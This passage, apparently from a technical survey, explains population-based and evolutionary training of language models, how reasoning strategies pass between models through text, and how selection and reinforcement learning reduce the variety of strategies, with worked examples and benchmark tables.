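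Selection plays no role when there is only one teacher and one student. Yet this pair beats the single model on most of the tests, and its student's average is practically the same as that of the students in the population. On these averages, the whole gain comes from splitting the roles. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also call the split the main driver. They write that their merging and mutation operators only rearrange what adapters have already learned, and that new behaviour comes from the training that follows.

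LiveCodeBench is the exception. The pair gained almost nothing on it, while the population's students scored about 10 points higher than the pair. A population of eight teachers and eight students was also ahead of the pair after half as much training, with students at 20.9%. Having several teachers and students seems to help on contest problems, for at least two possible reasons. Selection may have spread a useful adapter through the population, or students may have benefited from facing several different teachers, which would happen even without replacement.

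A run with four teachers and four students and no replacement would distinguish between these explanations, but Creus Castanyer and colleagues don't report one. They mention an ablation of the replacement settings when describing their setup, but it varies only the number of adapters. The four students' scores on LiveCodeBench have a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, but this doesn't settle the question either. The students trained with the same teachers and may share ancestors, so they aren't four independent repetitions.

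The population also used more computation. Each of its eight adapters had as many attempts and updates as the single model, so the population had eight times as many in total. Sharing the base model kept the running time down to 80 hours, compared with 61 for the single model. Eight separate AZR models would be a fairer comparison, because a population can copy the best of eight training runs while a single model has only one.

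PopuLoRA most clearly succeeds at keeping the problems from becoming trivial. Creus Castanyer and colleagues measured how deeply the teachers' programs were nested, how many separate paths ran through them, and how many lines and variables they had. All four measures fell over time for the single model and rose for the population. But programs that look harder aren't necessarily hard to reason about. The paper's example from one of the population's teachers at step 100 is a six-line function that adds up the entries labelled "value" in a list.

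They also tracked policy entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it puts nearly all of it on one. The single model's entropy fell almost to zero, so repeated attempts at a problem would come out nearly identical. The population's teachers kept a moderate level of entropy. Answers in the population grew to about 1,000 tokens, compared with about 250 for the single model. The extra length leaves room for checking and for trying small cases, but it could also come simply from problems that involved longer programs, and nobody counted the heuristics in the answers.

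### Language models with the copying switched off

In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison that PopuLoRA lacks, in a simpler setting without teachers. They trained a population of eight LoRA variants of Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning on the same set of problems, and compared it with independent runs given the same total computation.

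Their copying rule is cautious because scores on a small validation set are noisy. The program overwrites a variant only if it is one of the bottom two and its score trails the leader's by more than 5% of the leader's score and by more than the standard deviation of the population's scores. If the gap is smaller but still noticeable, the variant keeps its weights and only its settings change. The replacement can also come from a saved earlier state of any variant, if that state scored at least as well as the current leader.

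One experiment used a mixture of science, mathematics, programming and instruction-following problems that Nvidia had assembled to train its Nemotron models. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved by the eight variants on average and by the variant with the highest validation score.

| Method | Average variant | Best variant |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs, same settings | 49.3 | 56.8 |
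| Independent runs, varied settings | 45.9 | 60.0 |
| Settings change during training, no copying | 52.2 | 57.0 |
| Settings change during training, with copying | 60.6 | 62.0 |
| The same with copying, repeated | 59.8 | 60.1 |

Copying raised the average variant's score by about 8 points but helped the best variant much less. Training eight independent variants with varied settings and keeping the best would have given a score of 60.0%, which matched one of the two runs with copying and was two points below the other. The program could also change the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words during tests, so some of the population's gain may not have come from its weights. With the temperature fixed, the average fell from 60.6% to 58.6%.

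Xu and colleagues ran an even cleaner test on logic puzzles, because they also tried copying without changing the settings. With carefully tuned starting settings, copying alone raised the average from 75.4% to 77.7%, while the best variant went from 78.0% to 77.8%. As the example of the four networks would suggest, the weaker variants caught up with the leader, which did not improve.

Copying helped far more when training went wrong. Xu and colleagues repeated the puzzle experiment with poorly chosen settings, including a doubled learning rate. The independent runs improved at first, then deteriorated to an average of 40.9%, with the best at 45.9%. With copying alone, the average was 70.1% and the best variant reached 70.5%. Letting the settings change as well raised the average to 76.4%. A variant that broke down could restart from a healthy one and recover from a failure that would have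 ruined a single run.

The population's best variant had mixed results on AppWorld, where a model carries out everyday tasks by writing code that operates simulated apps. It completed 86.9% of the standard test tasks, compared with 78.5% for the best independent run. On the harder set, it completed 64.2%, compared with 68.4% for the best independent run.

Good settings explain only part of the population's success. Xu and colleagues combined the final settings of the Nemotron population into one set and trained eight new variants with it from the start. These did better than the original independent runs but not as well as the population. The settings that work best late in training may not suit the beginning, and the new variants had no good weights to inherit from each other.

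It is less clear whether the variants reason differently. In a larger population of 16 on the logic puzzles, answers quickly became shorter and then levelled off in length, after which accuracy rose as policy entropy fell (correlation −0.71). In PopuLoRA, the weaker model had lower entropy, so entropy alone is a poor guide to reasoning quality. Rising accuracy with falling entropy would fit the variants using the base model's existing methods more consistently, which a pass@k comparison could test.

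## How a reasoning strategy passes between models as text

A reasoning strategy can pass between models as text as well as through copied weights. One model writes out how it solved a problem, and another reads the account or trains on it. Text can pass between models that share no weights, and people can read what is spreading. But the receiving model has to reconstruct the strategy from the text, so the result depends partly on how that model already tends to reason. Experiments show that text can transfer instructions for a particular task very well, but there is much less evidence that it transfers general reasoning heuristics.

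### Copying the successful

In the 1980s Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson built mathematical models of how culture evolves. Their models predict that rare innovations can survive if people choose to learn from successful or prestigious individuals. Joseph Henrich used the Price equation in 2004 to work out when such copying improves a skill over generations, a process known as cumulative culture. In his model, $N$ learners all copy the most skilled person. Their most common result is worse than the teacher's by an amount $\alpha$, but the results vary with a spread of $\beta$, so a few learners may surpass the teacher. The best of them teaches the next generation. On average, the skill then changes in each generation by

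$$\Delta\bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

The first term is the loss in transmission, and the second is the gain from picking the best of many learners. If the loss is five times the spread, the skill improves only in populations of at least 84 people, and if it is seven times the spread, the minimum rises to 616. The loss $\alpha$ is zero when a model's file is copied, but not when a strategy is copied through text.

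Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) tested selective copying of problem-solving strategies in *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*. They divided 3,450 people into 20 populations of 12 generations each. Participants had to put six images into a hidden order by comparing two at a time, and scored more for using fewer comparisons. In ten populations, they could see how well members of the previous generation had done and choose up to three to learn from. In the other ten, they couldn't see the scores.

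Two strategies became common. Selection sort is easy to explain because it makes the same 15 comparisons every time. Gnome sort chooses each comparison based on earlier results and sometimes needs only five, but it is harder to learn. Only 13% of the first generation, who worked alone, used it. Gnome sort came to dominate eight of the ten populations that could see scores. In the ten that couldn't, there was no selection, and selection sort dominated nine of them because it was easier to copy.

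Selection didn't make gnome sort easy to learn. Among people who learned from a high performer, 65% did not become high performers. A follow-up experiment found that people learned complex strategies better from demonstrations than from written descriptions. If the same is true of language models, they may learn a heuristic better from worked solutions than from advice about it.

Copying also helps only when there are good strategies to copy. In the simulations in *Cultural adaptation is maximised when intelligent individuals rarely think for themselves*, populations did best on hard tasks when highly intelligent individuals rarely invented anything and mostly recombined what others already knew.

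### Iterated learning

If nobody selects what to copy, repeated copying can erase the starting strategy. Griffiths and Kalish (2007) proved a result of this kind in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*. In iterated learning, each learner sees data $d$ from the previous learner, infers a hypothesis $h$ about what produced them, and uses it to produce data for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish assume that learners start with the same prior $p(h)$, the probability they give each hypothesis before seeing any data, and update it by Bayes' rule:

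$$p(h \mid d) = \frac{p(d \mid h)\,p(h)}{p(d)}$$

Each learner then draws a hypothesis at random with these probabilities. As the chain gets longer, the probability that a learner holds hypothesis $h$ approaches $p(h)$, whatever the first learner saw.

To see why, suppose that one learner's hypothesis already follows the prior. The data from that learner then follow $p(d)$, and the next learner holds $h$ with probability

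$$\sum_d p(h \mid d)\,p(d) = \sum_d p(d \mid h)\,p(h) = p(h)$$

Once the hypotheses follow the prior, they therefore continue to follow it. The process is a Markov chain because each step depends only on the one before. If every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other and the chain doesn't cycle with a fixed period, then by a standard theorem the distribution of hypotheses approaches the prior from any starting point.

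In a hypothetical chain of models, each model either checks its answers or doesn't, and the prior probability of checking is 20%. A checker's written solution shows signs of checking 90% of the time, and a non-checker's shows them 10% of the time. If the chain starts with a checker, the next model is a checker with probability 63%. This probability falls to 23% after five steps and eventually settles at 20%. Clearer solutions would slow the decline but not change the final probability.

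The result depends on how learners choose a hypothesis. If they always adopt the most probable one instead of drawing one at random, the chain in the example settles at 50%. But if the signs of checking appeared in 70% of checkers' solutions and 30% of non-checkers', these learners would never infer checking, and the heuristic would vanish in one step. A language model might choose either way, and *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) develops a method for telling random draws from deterministic choices.

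The proof also assumes that each learner gets information only from the previous one. A verifier adds outside information that selection can use. If the models in the example draw their hypotheses at random but are twice as likely to copy a checker as a non-checker, the share of checkers in a large population settles at about 39%. Selection nearly doubles the share, but the prior still keeps checkers in the minority.

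### Language models in a chain

Several experiments have used repeated copying without selection. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, ran 100 chains of 12 rounds with OpenAI's GPT-4. In one task, GPT-4 received the results of ten coin flips and estimated the coin's chance of landing heads. A program then simulated ten flips of a coin with that chance and gave GPT-4 the new results for the next round. The estimates in most chains drifted towards 0 or 100%, as they do in chains of human participants.

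This fits the theory, but it doesn't prove that GPT-4's prior favours extreme coins, because once GPT-4 answers 100%, the next ten flips are all heads and the chain may never leave that answer. In another task, on cause and effect, Zhu and Griffiths checked whether the recovered priors could predict GPT-4's other judgements. The recovered prior predicted them slightly better than a uniform prior for causes that produce an effect, but slightly worse for causes that prevent one.

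Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) had models pass on whole texts in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They used six models, 20 starting texts and three instructions: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. With five repetitions of each combination, this made 1,800 chains of 50 steps. They measured each text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, and fitted a line that predicts a property's final value from its initial value:

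$$\text{final} = I + s \times \text{initial}$$

If $s$ is 0, the starting text does not affect the outcome, and all chains are pulled to the same value. Perez and colleagues call this value an attractor and measure its strength as $1 - s$. Attractors were strongest when models continued the text and weakest when they rephrased it, so a narrow instruction preserved more of the original. Comparing models after a single step could also be misleading. In one comparison, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step but much more toxic after nine.

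None of these properties is a reasoning strategy, and the models' weights stayed fixed. The pattern can be more complicated when each model trains on the previous model's output. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) discusses a proof by Yi Ren and colleagues that repeated self-training steadily amplifies a model's biases if the model learns from its prompt in a Bayesian way. In the paper's own fine-tuning experiments, however, the tendency to build meanings systematically from parts rose and fell over the generations.

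### Agents that copy successful agents

Vallinder and Hughes (2024) added selection in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. Twelve copies of one model each wrote a strategy for a game in which players donate resources and the recipient gets twice what the donor gave. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote their own versions. Vallinder and Hughes did five runs of ten generations with each of three models.

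Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, became reliably more cooperative on average, though it did so in three of its five runs. In those three, agents donated an average of 50 to 54% in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, average resources fell slightly in all five runs.

All three models had the same selection rule, so the difference is probably partly due to transmission. In the best run for each model, new Claude agents were frequently more generous than the survivors they had learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were less generous. In the Price equation, such changes belong to the transmission term. Claude may therefore have improved as much because of its own tendency towards generosity as because new agents copied winners. Vallinder and Hughes varied the value of donations and the information about past behaviour, but a run with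 randomly chosen survivors would test this more directly.

Claude's strategies also became more elaborate, but not always more useful. For example, a tenth-generation strategy raised donations in the final 14% of rounds, although the agents never knew how many rounds were left.

Agents don't always copy what works, even when they can see it. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) studied a game in which players guess locations on a grid and can copy their neighbours. Two kinds of language-model agent copied a neighbour's guess 77% and 86% of the time, compared with 54% for people. But the agents mostly copied positions regardless of payoff. The correlation between copying and payoff was 0.42 for the agents that copied most and weaker for the other kind, compared with 0.69 for people.

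A breeder can avoid this problem by choosing what the next model sees. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), simple programmed agents copy the settings of agents that earn more. The paper's language-model agents instead propose rules in words, observe outcomes and vote, so selection depends partly on how well they interpret what they see.

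### Training on solutions that worked

STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, selects written solutions with a verifier and uses them to train a model:

1. The model writes a solution to each training problem, after seeing a few worked examples.
2. The program discards solutions with wrong answers.
3. For each problem the model got wrong, the program reveals the right answer and asks for a solution that leads to it.
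4. The program trains a fresh copy of the original model on the successful solutions and returns to step 1 with the result.

STaR restarts training from the original weights in each round, so only the written solutions carry over to the next. With GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, STaR scored 72.5% on a test of common-sense questions, compared with 60.0% after training on the answers alone, and 10.7% on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, compared with 5.8%.

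The filter favours any method that produces right answers more often. Suppose a model checks its answer in 20% of its solutions, and that 60% of the checked solutions are right, compared with 40% of the others. Checked solutions then make up 27% of those the program keeps. If the next model reproduces this mix and the accuracies stay the same, the odds of checking grow by half each round, and after four rounds 56% of the solutions kept include a check.

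Faulty reasoning also spreads this way if it happens to reach the right answer, and a method the model never tries can't spread. Revealing the answer in step 3 provides examples from harder problems, but the model may only be inventing a justification for an answer it has already seen.

A later method, SOAR, combines this kind of training with evolutionary search. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* applies it to ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few example grids. A model writes and revises programs that might express the rule, then trains on its attempts. Even a failed program can become a valid training example, because it correctly solves the different puzzle defined by its own outputs. SOAR solved 52% of the public test set, but this figure includes adaptation to the test puzzles, so it isn't a pass@1 score for a model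 that hasn't seen them before.

STaR and SOAR both train a model on solutions it wrote itself. They can show that a reasoning strategy transfers to new problems, but transferring it to a new model requires distillation, which can also pass on traits that don't appear in the text.

### Evolving written instructions

A strategy can also spread as a prompt, the instructions a model reads before each problem. Ren and colleagues describe changes to prompts as faster and easier to reverse than changes to weights, but less stable.

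Promptbreeder, which Fernando and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, keeps a population of prompts. It compares two of them on a batch of training questions and replaces the worse one with a mutated copy of the better one. A language model writes the mutated copy by following a second text called a mutation prompt. The mutation prompts evolve too, so selection can also improve how the program rewrites its prompts.

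Promptbreeder selects on scores alone. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) designed *GEPA* to use the model's written reasoning and any error messages as well. In each round, GEPA picks a prompt, runs it on a few training problems and gives the full record to a language model, which diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new version does better on those problems, GEPA adds it to the pool and tests it on a larger validation set.

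GEPA keeps each prompt that has the best score on at least one validation problem, even if another prompt has a higher average. It then removes any prompt that another matches or beats on every problem, and builds more often on those that lead on many problems. On four tests with Qwen3-8B, GEPA averaged 61.3% with this rule and 54.9% when it always built on the prompt with the highest average.

The table compares GEPA with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, on Qwen3-8B. It also shows how GPT-4.1 Mini, an OpenAI model, performed when Agrawal and colleagues gave it the prompts evolved on Qwen3-8B. HotpotQA and HoVer require searching several documents, IFBench tests precise instruction-following, and PUPA tests whether a system can use an outside model without revealing private information. The other two are mathematics tests. All figures are percentages.

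| Test | Qwen3-8B | Qwen, GRPO | Qwen, GEPA | GPT-4.1 Mini | GPT, Qwen's prompts | GPT, own GEPA prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 38.0 | 65.7 | 69.0 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 47.8 | 49.8 | 52.7 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 46.3 | 54.7 | 51.7 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 78.6 | 90.1 | 94.5 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 49.3 | 52.7 | 59.3 |
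| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 58.2 | 59.3 | 64.1 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.8 | 53.0 | 62.0 | 65.2 |

GEPA scored about 6 points higher than GRPO on average and used at most 7,051 attempts per test, compared with GRPO's 24,000. But most of its lead in score came from the two document-search tests. On the mathematics tests, GRPO scored 6 points higher on AIME-2025, and GEPA scored less than 1 point higher on LiveBench-Math.

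The prompts also worked on a model from a different company, raising GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points. About half of this gain came from HotpotQA, where the starting prompt was a single line that named the inputs and the output. A GEPA prompt evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini included an instruction to use the second search to look for missing information instead of paraphrasing the question. This instruction is a useful heuristic for searching documents, but it also describes the task to the model.

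The gains in mathematics transferred less well. Prompts evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini raised its scores by 10.0 points on AIME-2025 and 5.9 on LiveBench-Math, while prompts evolved on Qwen3-8B raised them by 3.3 and 1.1. AIME-2025 has 30 problems, so 3.3 points is equivalent to one problem.

A prompt can also greatly change a score without changing the reasoning. When Agrawal and colleagues evolved a prompt to lower performance instead of raising it, GPT-5 Mini's pass@1 on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%. The prompt added irrelevant trivia, and most responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of an answer. An evolved prompt could similarly raise a score merely by clearing up confusion about the format.

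GEPA can also merge lineages in a system with several prompts, taking the better-developed version of each prompt. Merging raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average from 65.2% to 66.4% but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 54.8% to 52.4%. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that they merged at the wrong time for Qwen, since merging helps most after the lineages have diverged.

### Training on records of a search

Evolved prompts and programs usually help with the task they were selected for, and the next search starts from scratch. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models how to search for improvements. Their method, *Evolution Fine-Tuning*, trains small models on a large model's attempts to improve programs.

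The teacher was Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, with 397 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues ran it inside OpenEvolve, a program that keeps a population of candidate solutions and asks a model to improve them. They used 371 tasks, including mathematical constructions, programming contests and faster code for graphics chips. After filtering, they had about 156,000 records, each containing an existing solution, feedback and the teacher's next version. The new version improved the score in only 39% of the records. They trained four students, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on 30,445 of these improvements.

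On the Erdős minimum overlap problem, a mathematical task where lower scores are better, the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 0.4036. Training only on improving steps lowered this to 0.3812, but including failed and neutral steps raised it to 0.4921, which is worse than without training. Failed steps became useful in a later training stage, which labelled them as bad examples. That stage raised the 8-billion-parameter student's average on six contest problems from 24.6 to 37.3 out of 100.

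Lee and colleagues report an average gain of 10.22% over the untrained models on 22 held-out tasks. The table gives relative gains on ten of these tasks and average scores on the six contest problems, which are among the other twelve.

| Student | Average gain, ten tasks | Median gain, ten tasks | Contest score before | Contest score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 1.6% | 0.2% | 0.0 | 6.1 |
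| 4 billion | 3.4% | 1.6% | 14.5 | 32.0 |
| 8 billion | 3.2% | 2.0% | 24.2 | 24.6 |
| 9 billion | 10.2% | 1.9% | 32.5 | 46.0 |

The largest student's average depends heavily on a 65% gain at packing circles into a square. Before training, that model did worse on the task than the untrained 2-billion-parameter model, so an unlucky baseline may explain part of the gain. Small percentages can still matter on these tasks. The same student improved by only 1.1% on the Erdős problem, but this closed almost all of its gap to the best human result.

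The gains suggest that something transfers to new tasks, especially as training on 355 tasks instead of 15 improved held-out performance by 14.1% on average. It is less clear what transfers. On one contest problem, the untrained model kept returning to a single approach, while the trained student combined methods from recommender systems and numerical optimisation, which looks like a wider range of strategies. On another task, the student switched to a faster software library that was common in its training examples, which looks more like knowledge of a tool.

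The students may also have learned to work with OpenEvolve in particular, since Lee and colleagues used it both to collect the training records and to run the tests. The researchers acknowledge that the skill may not carry over to other search programs. Before training, the smallest model scored zero on all six contest problems, so part of its later improvement could come from producing programs that run. The teacher was far larger than the students, and training on its finished programs alone, without the search records, might have helped as much.

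Most of the advantage disappeared when models could train on the test task. After reinforcement learning on the Erdős problem, the original Qwen3-8B reached 0.380956 and the student made from it reached 0.380948. On two circle-packing tasks, both models ended with the same scores.

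## How selection removes variety

Copying the best variants reduces the differences that selection depends on. A population of models can lose most of its variety within ten rounds through copying, chance or averaging. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect inside a single model, making some of its ways of solving problems common and others too rare to matter. Researchers still dispute whether it also adds new ways. Most of their experiments show that ordinary reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable on its first attempt, but often leaves it solving fewer problems when it gets hundreds of attempts at each.

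### Takeover, drift and blending

Suppose a breeder has 32 models and in each round overwrites the bottom quarter with one copy of each model in the top quarter. If one model and its descendants always rank highest, the lineage grows from 1 to 2, 4 and then 8 models in three rounds. It then fills the top quarter and gains eight models per round, so after six rounds all 32 models descend from one founder.

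A larger population delays takeover by one lineage only slightly, because the lineage doubles every round until it fills the top quarter. With 3,200 models, takeover takes 13 rounds. Doulazmi and colleagues applied this rule to 32 agents every million steps, so one lineage could have taken over within the first 6 million of a billion steps. In practice takeover is slower, because noisy scores and further training keep changing the ranking.

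Variety also disappears when no model is better than another. Take ten equally good models and make each member of the next generation by copying one of them at random. Any two of the new models have a one in ten chance of sharing a parent. The probability that two models trace back to different founders therefore shrinks by a tenth in each generation. For $N$ models after $t$ generations, it is

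$$H_t = \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^t$$

With ten models and ten generations, this gives $0.9^{10}$, so about 35% of the variety remains. Biologists call this loss drift. A population of 1,000 would keep 99% of its variety over the same period, so size helps much more against drift than against takeover. GENOME also has ten variants and ten rounds, so luck strongly affects which founders' contributions survive. The exact rate of loss differs because GENOME always keeps its top scorers.

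Merging removes variety in a third way. If a weight has variance $\sigma^2$ across a large population and each child averages two randomly chosen parents $x$ and $y$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{x+y}{2}\right) = \frac{\sigma^2 + \sigma^2}{4} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2}$$

If every model in each round is a blend, less than a thousandth of the variance is left after ten rounds. If only 30% are blends, the variance falls by 15% a round, and about 20% is left after ten. Mutation restores some variance. If it adds $m$ per round and every model is a blend, the variance settles at $2m$, however varied the starting models were.

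In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin objected to Darwin's theory that if children are averages of their parents, a rare improvement is halved in each generation and fades before selection can spread it. Inheritance doesn't work this way, because parents pass on genes whole, and a gene that has no visible effect in one generation can reappear intact in the next. But Jenkin's objection does apply to models merged by averaging their weights. It doesn't apply to merges that take whole layers from one parent or the other, as in the layer reordering of Akiba and colleagues.

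Blending also differs from a takeover, which leaves one lineage intact and eliminates the others. After repeated blending, every founder has contributed something to the surviving models, but none of the founders' original combinations of weights remains.

### Different weights, same behaviour

These calculations count lineages or measure the spread of weights, but a breeder needs models that behave differently. Models can have different weights and the same output, as the two networks for $|x|$ did. Variants of one base model can also differ in ways that hardly affect what they write, which would explain how evolution strategies could move the weights so much further than GRPO yet reach similar scores.

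Variants with almost identical weights can also write entirely different solutions. If two variants always pick their most likely next word, and one gives 51% to a word that begins a proof by cases and 49% to a word that begins a direct calculation, while the other reverses these figures, the first will begin a proof by cases and the second a direct calculation. Two descendants of one founder can learn different methods in later training, so a count of founders can understate the remaining variety. To measure variety in reasoning, a breeder has to give the models the same problems and compare which problems each one solves, and how.

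### Merging close relatives

A breeder can still track similarity in weights as a warning that merging is running out of variety to combine. *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines the kinship of two models as the similarity of their task vectors, the changes that training made to their weights. It is usually measured as a correlation. Kinship is near 1 if training moved both models' weights in the same direction and near 0 if the changes are unrelated.

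Hu and colleagues started from three variants of Mistral-7B and repeatedly merged the top scorers. The best average over three tests rose from 66.28 for the best starting model to 66.84 in the first generation and 68.72 in the second, then stopped rising. The five merges in the next two generations joined models with a kinship of 0.93 to 0.98, and all scored below 68.72. In a second experiment, they also merged the best model with the model that had the lowest kinship to it. One merge of models with a kinship of 0.24 scored 69.06, and the best model of the fifth generation reached 69.13.

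Geometry explains much of the standstill. If two task vectors have the same length and a correlation, or kinship, of $r$, their average lies at a distance of $\sqrt{(1-r)/2}$ times that length from each parent. At a kinship of 0.95, the merged model is only 16% as far from each parent as the parents are from the base model. At 0.24, it is 62% as far. Merging close relatives is therefore unlikely to do harm or find anything new.

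The benefit of merging distantly related models is less certain. The gain from 68.72 to 69.13 is small enough that picking the best of several merges could explain it. The best merge in the first experiment, which scored 68.72, also joined closely related models, with a kinship of 0.93. Across a sample of published merges, higher kinship was associated with smaller changes in performance (correlation −0.59), but its link with improvement was weaker and could be due to chance. Kinship is therefore a better predictor of how much a merge will change a model than of whether the change will help. Hu and colleagues also use kinship to decide when to stop searching. Stopping once the top models' kinship passed 0.9 would have saved about 30% of the time with almost no loss in performance.

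### Selection among one model's own solutions

A single model's repeated attempts at a problem can also form a population. The model may try small cases on some attempts and set up an equation on others. Reinforcement learning selects among these solutions, and the share of attempts that use each strategy corresponds to that strategy's frequency in a population.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse an idealised model with a fixed set of strategies. Strategy $i$ has a logit $\eta_i$, and the model uses it with probability

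$$w_i = \frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}$$

This conversion of logits into probabilities is called a softmax. Let $r_i$ be the strategy's average reward and $\bar{R}$ the average reward of the whole model. Ordinary policy gradient, which changes the logits in the direction that raises $\bar{R}$ fastest, then gives

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar{R})$$

The factor $w_i$ is there because a common strategy contributes more to the average. If two strategies $i$ and $j$ earn the same reward $r$, subtracting one equation from the other gives

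$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{w_i}{w_j} = (w_i - w_j)(r - \bar{R})$$

As long as both strategies do better than average and $i$ is more common than $j$, the right-hand side is positive. The difference between their probabilities then grows at a rate proportional to its current size, even though $i$ is no better than $j$.

Evolutionary theory has a standard equation without this bias, the replicator equation:

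$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar{R})$$

Under replicator dynamics, each strategy grows at a rate that depends only on its own reward and the average. The logarithm of the ratio between two strategies' probabilities changes at the rate $r_i - r_j$, so the ratio stays constant if they earn the same reward. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) describes how to get this behaviour from a softmax by using the natural gradient, which measures a step's size by how much it changes the probabilities rather than the logits.

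For example, a model might use strategy A on 50% of attempts, B on 25% and C on 25%, where A and B always work and C never does. Solving the two sets of equations gives the shares below, as percentages.

| Right answers | A, policy gradient | B, policy gradient | A, replicator | B, replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| 93.4 | 70.1 | 23.4 | 62.3 | 31.1 |
| 98.4 | 82.0 | 16.4 | 65.6 | 32.8 |
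| 99.9 | 95.4 | 4.5 | 66.6 | 33.3 |

Under policy gradient, B nearly vanishes while accuracy rises from 98.4% to 99.9%. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the ratio keeps rising but do not establish its limit. In this example, it grows without limit. The equations keep the difference between $e^{-\eta_B}$ and $e^{-\eta_A}$ constant, which puts a ceiling on B's logit. The three logits always add up to the same total, so as C's falls without limit, A's must rise without limit. A's share therefore approaches 100%.

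The reward does not penalize this loss of variety. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that once a model gives only right answers, every way of dividing its probability among the correct solutions earns the same reward. Which solutions survive then depends on the details of the training algorithm.

Real models don't have a separate logit for each strategy, and theorists disagree about which equation fits them. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives strategy-level equations for GRPO and two related methods, and concludes that all three amplify the model's existing preferences. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) treats GRPO as close to replicator dynamics, which would preserve the relative proportions of equally good strategies.

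Training also has its own form of drift, because it samples only a few attempts at each problem. A strategy that the model uses 2% of the time has an 85% chance of not appearing in a group of eight attempts. In *Stochastic evolution in populations of ideas*, Nicole, Sollich and Galla (2016) model reinforcement learning as a finite population in which ideas can die out by chance. Their population has no mutation, so a lost idea cannot return. A language model's probabilities never reach exactly zero, but a strategy that comes up once in a million attempts is effectively lost.

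### What many attempts reveal

Accuracy on a single attempt doesn't show this loss. Imagine one model that has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, and another that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. The first scores 10% at pass@1 and 99.9% at pass@64, while the second scores 50% at both. The first overtakes the second at seven attempts. Training that turned the first model into the second would look like a fivefold improvement to anyone who measured only pass@1.

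Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossing between base models and versions trained by reinforcement learning, in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems with few attempts, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

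On Minerva, training increased the number of problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved almost every time, and also the number it never solved. On AIME24, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. Yue and colleagues also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions. On the only two problems they checked, the solutions resembled the base model's own more typical answers. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on that stronger reasoning model's solutions) beat its base model at every number of attempts.

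Part of a base model's lead at large k could come from more varied guesses. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly at random would hit the right one within 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Guessing is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because Yue and colleagues found sound reasoning in their manual checks, and the same crossing appeared in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests.

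Liu explains theoretically why the curves cross. Training changes how often a model uses each method across all problems at once, and the probabilities have to add up to 1, so using one method more means using others less. Suppose a general method solves nine problems out of ten, a special method solves only the tenth, and the model uses them on 80% and 20% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 74%, and its pass@64 is practically 100%. If training raises the general method to 99.9% of attempts, pass@1 rises to 89.9% and pass@64 drops to 90.6%. Under replicator dynamics, the special method would still become rarer, because it earns less reward on average.

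Liu proves that when each strategy is the only one that works on some problems, every gain in pass@1 makes at least one problem harder to solve. If the loss falls on the problems that were already hardest, the base model must have the higher pass@k once k is large enough. The result depends on the strategies being irreplaceable. In one of Liu's counterexamples, each of three strategies is the best on one of three problems, but the third does nearly as well as the others on their problems. A model that used the first two on 60% and 40% of attempts would solve the problems 96%, 94% and 50% of the time. Switching entirely to the third changes these rates to 96%, 96% and 100%, so no problem becomes harder even though the model has dropped two strategies.

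### Entropy collapse

Researchers often track the loss of variety during training through policy entropy. For options with probabilities $p_i$, it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

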